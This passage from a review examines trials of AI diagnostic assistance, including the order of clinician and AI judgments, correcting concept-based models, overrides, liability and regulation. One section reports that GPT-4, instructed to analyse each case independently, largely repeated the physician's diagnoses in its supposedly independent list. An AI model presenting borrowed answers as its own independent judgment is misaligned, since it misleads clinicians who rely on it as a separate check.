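The premise about agreement follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose a physician's diagnosis is right for 70 patients in 100 and the AI's for 80, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right for 56 patients and both are wrong for 6. If they name the same wrong diagnosis for 2 of those 6, they agree on 58 patients, and the shared diagnosis is right for 56 of them, or 97%. Now suppose the AI has seen the physician's diagnosis and repeats it for half the patients, judging the rest as before. They agree on 79 patients, but the shared diagnosis is right for only 63 of them, or 80%. Disagreement would flag 28 of the physician's 30 errors in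 the first case but only 14 in the second.

The other premises need evidence, and the best-known early trial of a chatbot for diagnosis did not control the order at all.

### GPT-4 with no fixed order

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Half could also use GPT-4, and they decided when to consult it and what to tell it.

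For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 92%, far higher than the physicians who could consult it.

Physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against the diagnoses and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A language model readily fills in every box, while a physician with an hour for six cases may leave some blank.

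In the patient-management trial mentioned earlier, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided on tests and treatment as each case unfolded. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. But graders gave credit for good suggestions and did not deduct points for bad ones, so GPT-4's advice could hardly lower a score. Longer answers also scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

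### Two analyses side by side

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, took the 2024 result as a sign that clinicians needed a better way of working with the model. They left GPT-4 unchanged and wrote detailed instructions for it. The clinician and the model were each to analyse the case, and the system would then combine their analyses in a table listing every diagnosis, who had proposed it and the evidence for and against it. The system also marked where they agreed and disagreed, criticised the diagnoses and invited the clinician to discuss them. The researchers drew partly on ATTENDING, the 1983 program that critiqued an anaesthetist's plan.

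For the breathless woman, the table might show that both the physician and the AI suggested pneumonia, only the physician suggested heart failure, and only the AI suggested a blood clot. The entry for pneumonia might include a note that an infection explains the fever but not the swollen ankles.

The trial included 70 US physicians and used the same vignettes and scoring as the 2024 trial. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered each case with conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept what they had written.

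| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Both orders produced augmentation without complementarity. (The trial's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their own first answers, not the score of a separate group, so their 6.8-point gain is a before-and-after comparison. Some of that gain could have come from taking a second look at the case, with or without AI. The 9.9-point gain is a difference between randomly assigned groups, but it compares one group's final answers with the other's first answers. Only the comparison between the two orders is a randomised comparison of final answers.

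That comparison was inconclusive overall. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3.0 points higher (−1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. On the 4 points awarded for the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points (1.1 to 16). This result is evidence against a general rule that the clinician should go first, though it is one of several secondary results from a fairly small trial.

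Consulting the AI second also lowered some scores. The score for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, or 8%. The rises added up to 102 points and the falls to 13, so the gains outweighed the losses on this scale. Whether they would for patients depends on what the 12 mistakes were, since a point lost for a missing blood test counts the same as a point lost for a missed heart attack. Everett and colleagues call for assessing how often such mistakes occur and how severe they are before anyone deploys this kind of system.

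The researchers attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design. This is plausible because the model alone did about equally well in both trials. But nobody randomly assigned physicians to the new system or an ordinary chatbot. The later participants also had more practice with generative AI, which 39% used at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2024.

### When the AI has seen the clinician's answer

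The model's instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues examined 58 exchanges on two of the vignettes, half from each group. When the model had received the physician's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had received only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

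The sample is small and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts, but the gap in diagnoses is very large. The gap also fits the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, in which a clinician's misleading reasoning made several models less accurate.

The trial therefore never tested the third arrangement. In one group the physicians had seen the AI's opinion, and in the other the AI had been given the physicians' opinions. AI first may have appeared better partly because it was the only order in which the model gave an independent opinion.

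Telling the model to ignore the physician's diagnosis is a weak safeguard, because the diagnosis is still part of the text the model uses to produce its answer. Software can avoid the problem by sending the model the case alone, storing its answer, and adding the physician's diagnosis only in a later request. Bihorac advises hospitals to ask for a demonstration before buying a diagnostic tool. In the demonstration, the physician and the AI should each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and the vendor should then show what happens when they disagree.

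Although the system invited discussion, physicians often had little or none. About a third of the AI-second physicians (14 of 43) typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, compared with 3 of the 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed something in their answers. Physicians who did engage could catch mistakes. One objected that the model had described the patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the model withdrew the claim.

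### Heart sounds from a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians who commit to an answer first are better at rejecting wrong advice. Eighteen final-year medical students and 30 physicians classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. They all read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

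Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the recording themselves first, a form of cognitive forcing, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. As the AI got worse, participants' final accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who saw the AI's answer first were 65% accurate, and those who judged first were 52% accurate. The questions were yes-or-no, so those who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong answer almost half the time. Their unaided accuracy had not declined significantly, but their confidence in their unaided answers had, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements with the AI.

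Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. They did not have information that would normally expose a failing system, such as the patient's other symptoms. They could replay the sound and look at its visual trace, but in the last block the researchers had deliberately attached the wrong trace. As in the bone-age department, participants had little other evidence to settle a disagreement.

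The AI-first group's better result in the last block is hard to explain. If seeing an answer first makes people follow it, that group should have done worse with an AI that was always wrong. With only 24 people in each group, the difference may be due to chance.

### Correct advice that doctors rejected

In a kidney disease trial, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions seldom gave up a right answer, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, on difficult vignettes. One group worked without AI. The other answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

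The correct diagnosis was among the participants' top three 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%. When participants had been wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only 1 of 69 answers that had been right at the start became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was right too, so they don't show how often doctors resisted wrong advice.)

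Self-anchoring, or sticking to one's own first judgment, was therefore a major problem in this trial, while automation bias was a minor one. Everyone in the AI group made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell from this trial whether that order caused this pattern.

People may also judge less carefully when they know help is coming. In this trial, the AI group's first answers included the correct diagnosis only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that never received help, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. This difference may be due to chance. But if doctors treat the first answer as a formality, recording it won't provide a proper independent opinion for the comparison. Before-and-after studies would also exaggerate the benefit of AI. Here the gain is 32 points measured from the AI group's first answers, but 20 points measured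 from the control group. There is no sign of less careful judgment in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where first answers scored 75%, about the same as the 2024 control group's 74% on the same cases.

Patient trust, as well as accuracy, may be a reason to choose one order over another. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reports that people reading about a consultation trusted it less when the doctor used diagnostic AI while making the decision. Trust fell less when the doctor and the AI worked in sequence.

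### Pooling answers without a conversation

If clinicians often reject good advice, a formula could instead combine their independent answers with the AI's, so that nobody has to be persuaded. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on vignettes. The study combined 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

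The method first matches different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then gets 1 point for being first on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The method multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate the list's source was on a separate set of cases. Suppose the physician has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.5. For the breathless woman, the physician lists heart failure and then a blood clot. The model lists pneumonia, then heart failure, then a clot.

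| Diagnosis | From the physician | From the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Blood clot | 1/2 | 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 | 1 |

Heart failure comes first, although the model has the greater weight and ranked pneumonia higher. The formula uses the model's second-ranked diagnosis, which a physician reading only the top of the list would miss.

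Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, or groups made up only of physicians or only of models. Adding a physician helped even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician, mainly because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, it left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians left it out in 49% of cases, and a model had listed it in 31% to 51% of those. This is good evidence for the premise that clinicians and AI make different errors, at least for models of that generation. Stronger models will miss fewer diagnoses that a physician could supply.

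Pooling is a useful baseline for any system that relies on discussion. Discussion takes the clinician's time and lets each side influence the other, so it should produce better decisions than combining the same two answers with a formula. None of the trials described above made this comparison. Everett and colleagues could make a rough version of it with existing data by pairing the AI-second physicians' first answers with the lists the model produced for the AI-first group, since the two were produced independently. If the pooled lists were as good as the final ones, the discussion would have added little to the diagnoses.

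A formula has drawbacks in a hospital. It produces a ranked list, so someone still has to choose a treatment. It also can't prompt staff to check something they may have missed, such as the patient's ankles.

### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, a system at the Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, lets the clinician judge first and then comments on the plan while there is still time to change it. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a year's internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound on any other day.

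Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far. It returns one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
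- Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes every decision. An earlier version of the AI ran when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The current version checks every visit in the background.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Slower reasoning models might have given better comments, but Penda preferred fast models whose comments arrived in time. The team also had to raise the threshold for red alerts, because at first gaps in the patient's history triggered them too often.

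Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The share of visits whose first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians had started to anticipate the comments. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

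The reviewers judged care from the written record, which AI Consult also comments on. A clinician who responds to an alert by adding a missing detail improves the record and perhaps the care. Several of the researchers also worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the system, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed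 after adjustment because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's records. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as in the control group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But correct antibiotic use was similar in both groups, as were the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, so it is not clear that the better-rated plans changed treatment.

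There was also little room for patients to do better, since about 98% in both groups had no treatment failure. In 1,000 red alerts that experts examined, clinicians also followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts rated 92% of the comments as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The system cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so even a small benefit could justify using it. The trial found no harm attributable to the system, but it did not rule out zero benefit to patients.

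## Correcting and overruling the system

Suppose an X-ray model reports pneumonia for the breathless woman, but the physician finds the same hazy patch on an X-ray from two years ago. If the system allows it, the physician can correct the output by entering that the patch is an old scar and letting the system recalculate. She can instead overrule the system and treat the woman for heart failure. She can also report the mistake so that the developers can change the model for later patients.

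A system may allow only some of these acts. A physician can overrule a model that returns only a probability, but can't correct how it reached that probability. Overruling the model also doesn't change it, so it may make the same mistake with the next patient who has a scar.

### Correcting a finding

A concept bottleneck model lets a physician correct the findings behind its diagnosis. The first part of the model uses the image to estimate the probability of each of several named findings, called "concepts". The second part calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone, so they form a bottleneck between the image and the diagnosis.

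An invented model for pneumonia might use two findings, effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or pus):

score = −2 + 1.5 × effusion + 2 × consolidation.

The model turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>). For the breathless woman, it estimates 0.2 for effusion and 0.9 for consolidation, so the score is 0.1 and the probability of pneumonia is about 52%. The physician knows that the patch is a scar and sets consolidation to 0, which lowers the score to −1.7 and the probability to about 15%. If the physician were unsure whether a scar explained the whole patch, she could enter 0.5 and get 33%.

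She learns that the diagnosis depended mostly on the patch. The correction changes the estimate a lot but does not settle the choice of treatment, because 15% is still above the 10% at which antibiotics were worthwhile in the earlier example.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues applied this older idea to modern neural networks. One of their models graded knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so having to name the findings did not make the model less accurate. When the researchers replaced the model's estimates of two findings with a radiologist's readings, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

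No clinician took part in this test. The researchers entered readings already on file and treated them as correct. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that a radiologist and such a model might together outperform either alone, and said they would need studies with people to show this.

Later tests make the same simplification. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing every wrong finding with the right one raised the score by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and only 0.011 for masses, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, in which a language model diagnoses skin lesions from named findings, also reports better accuracy after replacing all the findings with the true ones.

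A physician doesn't know in advance which findings are wrong, may change a right one to a wrong one, and has time to check only a few. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore limits the number of corrections and directs them at the findings most likely to change the prediction. In the example, the physician would check consolidation before effusion, because correcting consolidation can move the score by 1.8 points, while correcting effusion can move it by at most 1.2. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses experts' mistakes by training the model to decide when to pass a finding to an expert.

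### When a correction makes the answer worse

Suppose the woman's X-ray also shows an effusion that the model missed. With both findings corrected, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. When the physician corrected only consolidation, the probability fell to 15%, which is further from 38% than the original 52% was, because the model's two errors had partly cancelled each other out.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting only some of a model's features makes its predictions worse. They used models that identify birds from 50 features, such as wing colour, and corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained to perform well once every feature is correct, 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the average prediction was worse than with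 no corrections. When the researchers added a penalty during training for any correction that made the prediction worse, the figure fell to 51.4%.

The average harm was tiny, even though the percentages sound alarming. Without the penalty, the worst point along the way still typically raised the loss by only 0.0054, about the same as lowering the probability given to the right answer from 50% to 49.7%. But an average over thousands of photographs can hide a few large errors, which would matter most for a patient.

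Corrections can also go wrong because of leakage, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as estimates that carry more information than the findings they are named after. The 0.9 for consolidation might partly reflect that the image came from a portable machine. When the physician replaces it with 0, she unknowingly deletes that information too. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a model they had trained almost entirely to get the arthritis grade right. The model's estimates of the findings no longer matched the real ones well, and replacing them with the true values made its grades slightly worse.

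Training a model so that corrections do less harm has a catch, because a model that ignores every correction does no harm at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, separate the two effects of corrections:

loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain.

Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make the prediction worse, and gain is the average reduction from those that improve it. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 0.50. Model A has a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.20, so its corrected loss is 0.35. Model B has a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.10, so its corrected loss is 0.42. A hospital that compared only harm would choose B and get worse diagnoses.

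Lai and colleagues found this pattern in models that judge from ultrasound whether a breast lump is malignant. The ultrasound findings were six standard descriptors, such as the lump's margin and orientation. The researchers compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. When both kinds of model started from the same prediction, training for the worst correction reduced harm but lost more gain in all 21 comparisons. A developer's statement that corrections rarely do harm therefore does not show that they help.

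### Corrections that shift a rival diagnosis

The invented score covers only pneumonia, but the physician is choosing between pneumonia and heart failure. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built a model that covers several diseases together. A radiologist specified which of 11 findings each disease can cause. Consolidation is strongly linked to pneumonia and an enlarged heart to heart failure, while a hazy opacity is weakly linked to both. The model estimates the findings from the image, then infers which combinations of diseases could have produced them. A probabilistic version of QMR used the same kind of calculation around 1990, but it could not read images.

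In an invented example, 20% of breathless patients have pneumonia and 20% have heart failure, independently of each other. Pneumonia has a 60% chance of causing a hazy patch, heart failure has a 40% chance, and there is a 5% chance that one appears for some other reason. Once the model finds a patch, the probability of pneumonia is 56% and the probability of heart failure is 43%. The physician then notices that the heart is enlarged, which is true of 70% of patients with heart failure and 10% of the rest. When she enters this, the probability of heart failure rises to 84%. The probability of pneumonia falls to 38%, although she entered nothing about infection, because heart failure is now the more likely explanation for the patch.

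The model scored 0.80, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary network, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Rafferty and colleagues took the right answers from radiologists' written reports, so the scores measure agreement with those reports. They evaluated accuracy, calibration and explanations, but not what happens when a clinician corrects a finding.

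### Steering an image search

Some experts prefer to correct a system by pointing to what they want instead of naming it. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Given an image of a sample, SMILY retrieves similar images from past patients with known diagnoses. The search may match the surrounding tissue when the pathologist is interested in a single gland.

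SMILY gives pathologists three ways to redirect a search. They can crop the image to one region, mark some results as good examples, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands. The neural network represents each image as a list of 128 numbers, which act as coordinates that place similar images close together. The researchers used about 20 labelled images to find the direction in which glands become more fused. Moving the slider shifts the search along that direction and retrieves the nearest images. The network does not change, so the pathologist's adjustments do not carry over to the next patient.

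Twelve pathologists tested these tools on difficult prostate images. They rated the retrieved images more useful with the tools than with an ordinary list of results (4.7 versus 3.7 out of 7), and reported slightly less effort and more trust. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate, but a study this small could detect only a large difference.

The pathologists also used the tools to test ideas. The degree of gland fusion helps to separate two grades of prostate cancer, so some pathologists moved the gland fusion slider back and forth to see where their own case fell between past cases of each grade. But a pathologist could also adjust the search until it returned mostly the grade they already favoured, then treat the results as independent support. To guard against this, they could look at the results for both grades before choosing one.

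### Editing a draft

With a language model, the clinician can correct the text itself. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests this with a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. AMIE interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give individual advice, and a second AI agent checks each message for advice before it is sent. The system then drafts a medical note with a diagnosis and plan, along with a message to the patient. A physician reads the draft beside the full conversation, can edit any part of it, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

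Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE doing the interview and draft, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know which of the three they were reviewing. They approved the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of AMIE's cases and 80% of the early-career physicians' cases. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

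The edits did less good than one might hope. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of scenarios:

| Who wrote the draft | Edits improved the diagnosis | Edits did not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 4 | 56 |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 10 | 50 |
| Early-career physician | 12 | 48 |

In 13 of the 56 AMIE cases where edits did not improve the diagnosis, they made it worse. This is consistent with a better draft having fewer errors to correct and more right answers that edits can spoil. Some of the loss may also have occurred because supervisors often cut AMIE's long justifications, and raters may have wanted the removed material. Other edits added something important, such as advice that the patient needed more urgent care.

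Vedadi and colleagues caution that the restrictions were unfamiliar to the clinicians and probably made them look less capable than they are. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Physicians watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The patients' own doctors received a transcript and summary but not AMIE's treatment plan, so the study does not show whether editing such plans works better in practice. These doctors' own plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

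### Liability for a wrong override

A physician who overrules a system takes a legal risk that she would avoid by correcting it and accepting the new answer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments on how large that risk might be. In the main experiment, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

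| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants about the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it.

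The radiologist was wrong in every version of these cases, so the experiment measures the penalty for a mistaken override. A physician who rightly overrules an AI will seldom face a lawsuit over it. But she can't be sure beforehand that she is right, so the penalty can discourage correct overrides as well as mistaken ones.

A rough calculation suggests that the penalty alone would change a radiologist's decisions only moderately. Suppose a missed bleed is nine times as bad for her as an unnecessary scan, so a further scan is worth ordering when the chance of a bleed is above 10%. If the AI's flag makes a missed bleed 1.3 times as bad for her (73% against 56%), the threshold falls to about 8%. The larger distortion may be that an unnecessary scan has little downside for the radiologist, since the patient and the insurer bear most of the burden. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries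 about this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves.

Reviewing a scan a second time seems to give radiologists some protection from blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had reviewed it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both cases, so participants were rewarding care rather than accuracy. A second look that adds no new evidence, like those in the bone-age department, could therefore protect a doctor in court without helping the patient.

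### Who should carry the responsibility

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026) that requiring clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the tool was right, the specialist is liable for the delay. They object that this assumes busy clinicians can look after patients while reliably catching the errors of systems whose workings they can't see.

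Experiments on wrong advice support the second half of that objection. Whether the arrangement is fair is a separate question that depends on who could have prevented the harm. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a heart-screening tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The AMA wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a product to be held responsible for the errors it causes. It also wants developers to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

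The case for legally protecting doctors who follow an AI's mistaken advice is strongest when they could not have found the error, for instance because the system relied on an outdated test result they never saw. But if the law protected doctors who followed an AI and not those who overruled it, following it would become safer than it is now, and overruling it riskier by comparison. It would be fairer to judge both decisions by whether they were reasonable given what the doctor knew and could have checked.

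Without such a standard, physicians who are allowed to override the system may still hesitate to do so. The mock-jury studies do not show how often this happens, because they tested jurors, not doctors. But they do give a reason to interpret the diagnostic studies with care. The clinicians who rejected most of the correct advice they needed in those studies faced no risk of being sued. If they had, they might have accepted more advice, both right and wrong.

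The remedies with some evidence behind them are fairly modest. Courts can hear how often the AI is wrong, and hospitals can give radiologists time for a second look. Recording the reason for an override may also help, particularly if others can check it. For example, "same patch on the X-ray from two years ago" is much easier to defend than "clinical judgment".

### Rules on human review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 makes the chance to check an AI's reasons a legal test. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

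- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An X-ray model is therefore a device no matter how well it explains its results. A program that recommends a drug for heart failure and shows the guideline and patient data it used may not be one. The FDA, in guidance revised in January 2026, expects such software to describe its inputs, its logic and the data behind it in plain language.

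The rule requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and the physicians in McDonald's study of computer reminders did not review it. The exemption also removes the regulator's check, which the clinician's review is supposed to replace, so a poor review leaves the patient with no other safeguard of this kind.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives radiologists no time to question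 the system's output would have difficulty meeting the requirement for support.

The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to August 2, 2028. Neither the Act nor the US rule settles who pays when an override turns out to be wrong.

### Overrides as training data

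The overrides a hospital records can be poor training data, because each one reflects an expert's opinion that the model was wrong, and that opinion may be mistaken. In the knee study, more than half of the radiologists' overrides were wrong, so a model trained to copy them would have learned more errors than corrections. The edits to AMIE's drafts would have been even less suitable, because they made 13 diagnoses worse and 4 better.

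A physician's agreement with the model is no safer as a training label than disagreement. If a physician accepts "pneumonia" because the model suggested it, the hospital records a diagnosis of pneumonia. A later version trained on this record learns from the earlier model's answer as if it were the physician's own judgment.

The obvious remedy is to train the AI on what turned out to be wrong with each patient, but hospitals often learn this only for the patients they tested or treated. Suppose an AI flags 100 thyroid lumps as suspicious. Doctors biopsy 60, find 15 cancers, and override the AI on the other 40. If 2 of those 40 lumps are cancerous, the doctors chose very well. If 10 are, the cancer rate is 25% in both groups, and the doctors did no better than picking lumps at random. The hospital's records look the same in either case until the missed cancers are discovered, which may take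 years.

Treatment also changes the outcomes a hospital does see. When a model warns of sepsis and prompt antibiotics prevent the patient from getting worse, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. A new version might learn that such patients are at low risk. Treatment can also make a false label look true, as in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues.

Developers can reduce these problems in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. One is to check a random sample of overrides. Suppose doctors override the AI on 400 lumps, and the hospital recalls 40 of those patients at random for thorough follow-up and finds 2 cancers. The best estimate is 20 cancers among the 400, but with such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 2 to 68. The hospital would need to recall many more patients to judge how good its doctors' overrides were.

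Existing differences between doctors provide some of the same information. If one specialist biopsies nearly every flagged lump and another biopsies half of them, the first specialist's results show what the second one's untested lumps might contain. This works only if the two see similar patients, which is a reasonable assumption when a clinic assigns patients by rota but not when it sends difficult cases to the senior specialist.

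It also helps to record exactly what the clinician corrected. A developer learns very little from "not pneumonia", but "no consolidation, the patch is an old scar" identifies the part of the model that failed. TEIRESIAS took a similar approach in the 1970s and had experts identify which step of the reasoning was wrong. A corrected finding is still an opinion, but another radiologist can check it against the two X-rays without waiting for an outcome. For their ultrasound labels, Lai and colleagues had two readers describe each image independently, without seeing the AI's predictions, and a senior reader settled disagreements. A hospital could review a sample of its overrides in the same way.

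### Models that change after approval

In TEIRESIAS, the expert's new rule took effect immediately. A commercial X-ray model, by contrast, normally stays fixed between versions, and a physician's correction reaches the next version only if the hospital passes it on and the manufacturer uses it. This frustrates physicians who have to override the same mistake every week, but it also prevents one hospital's bad habits from immediately changing the model.

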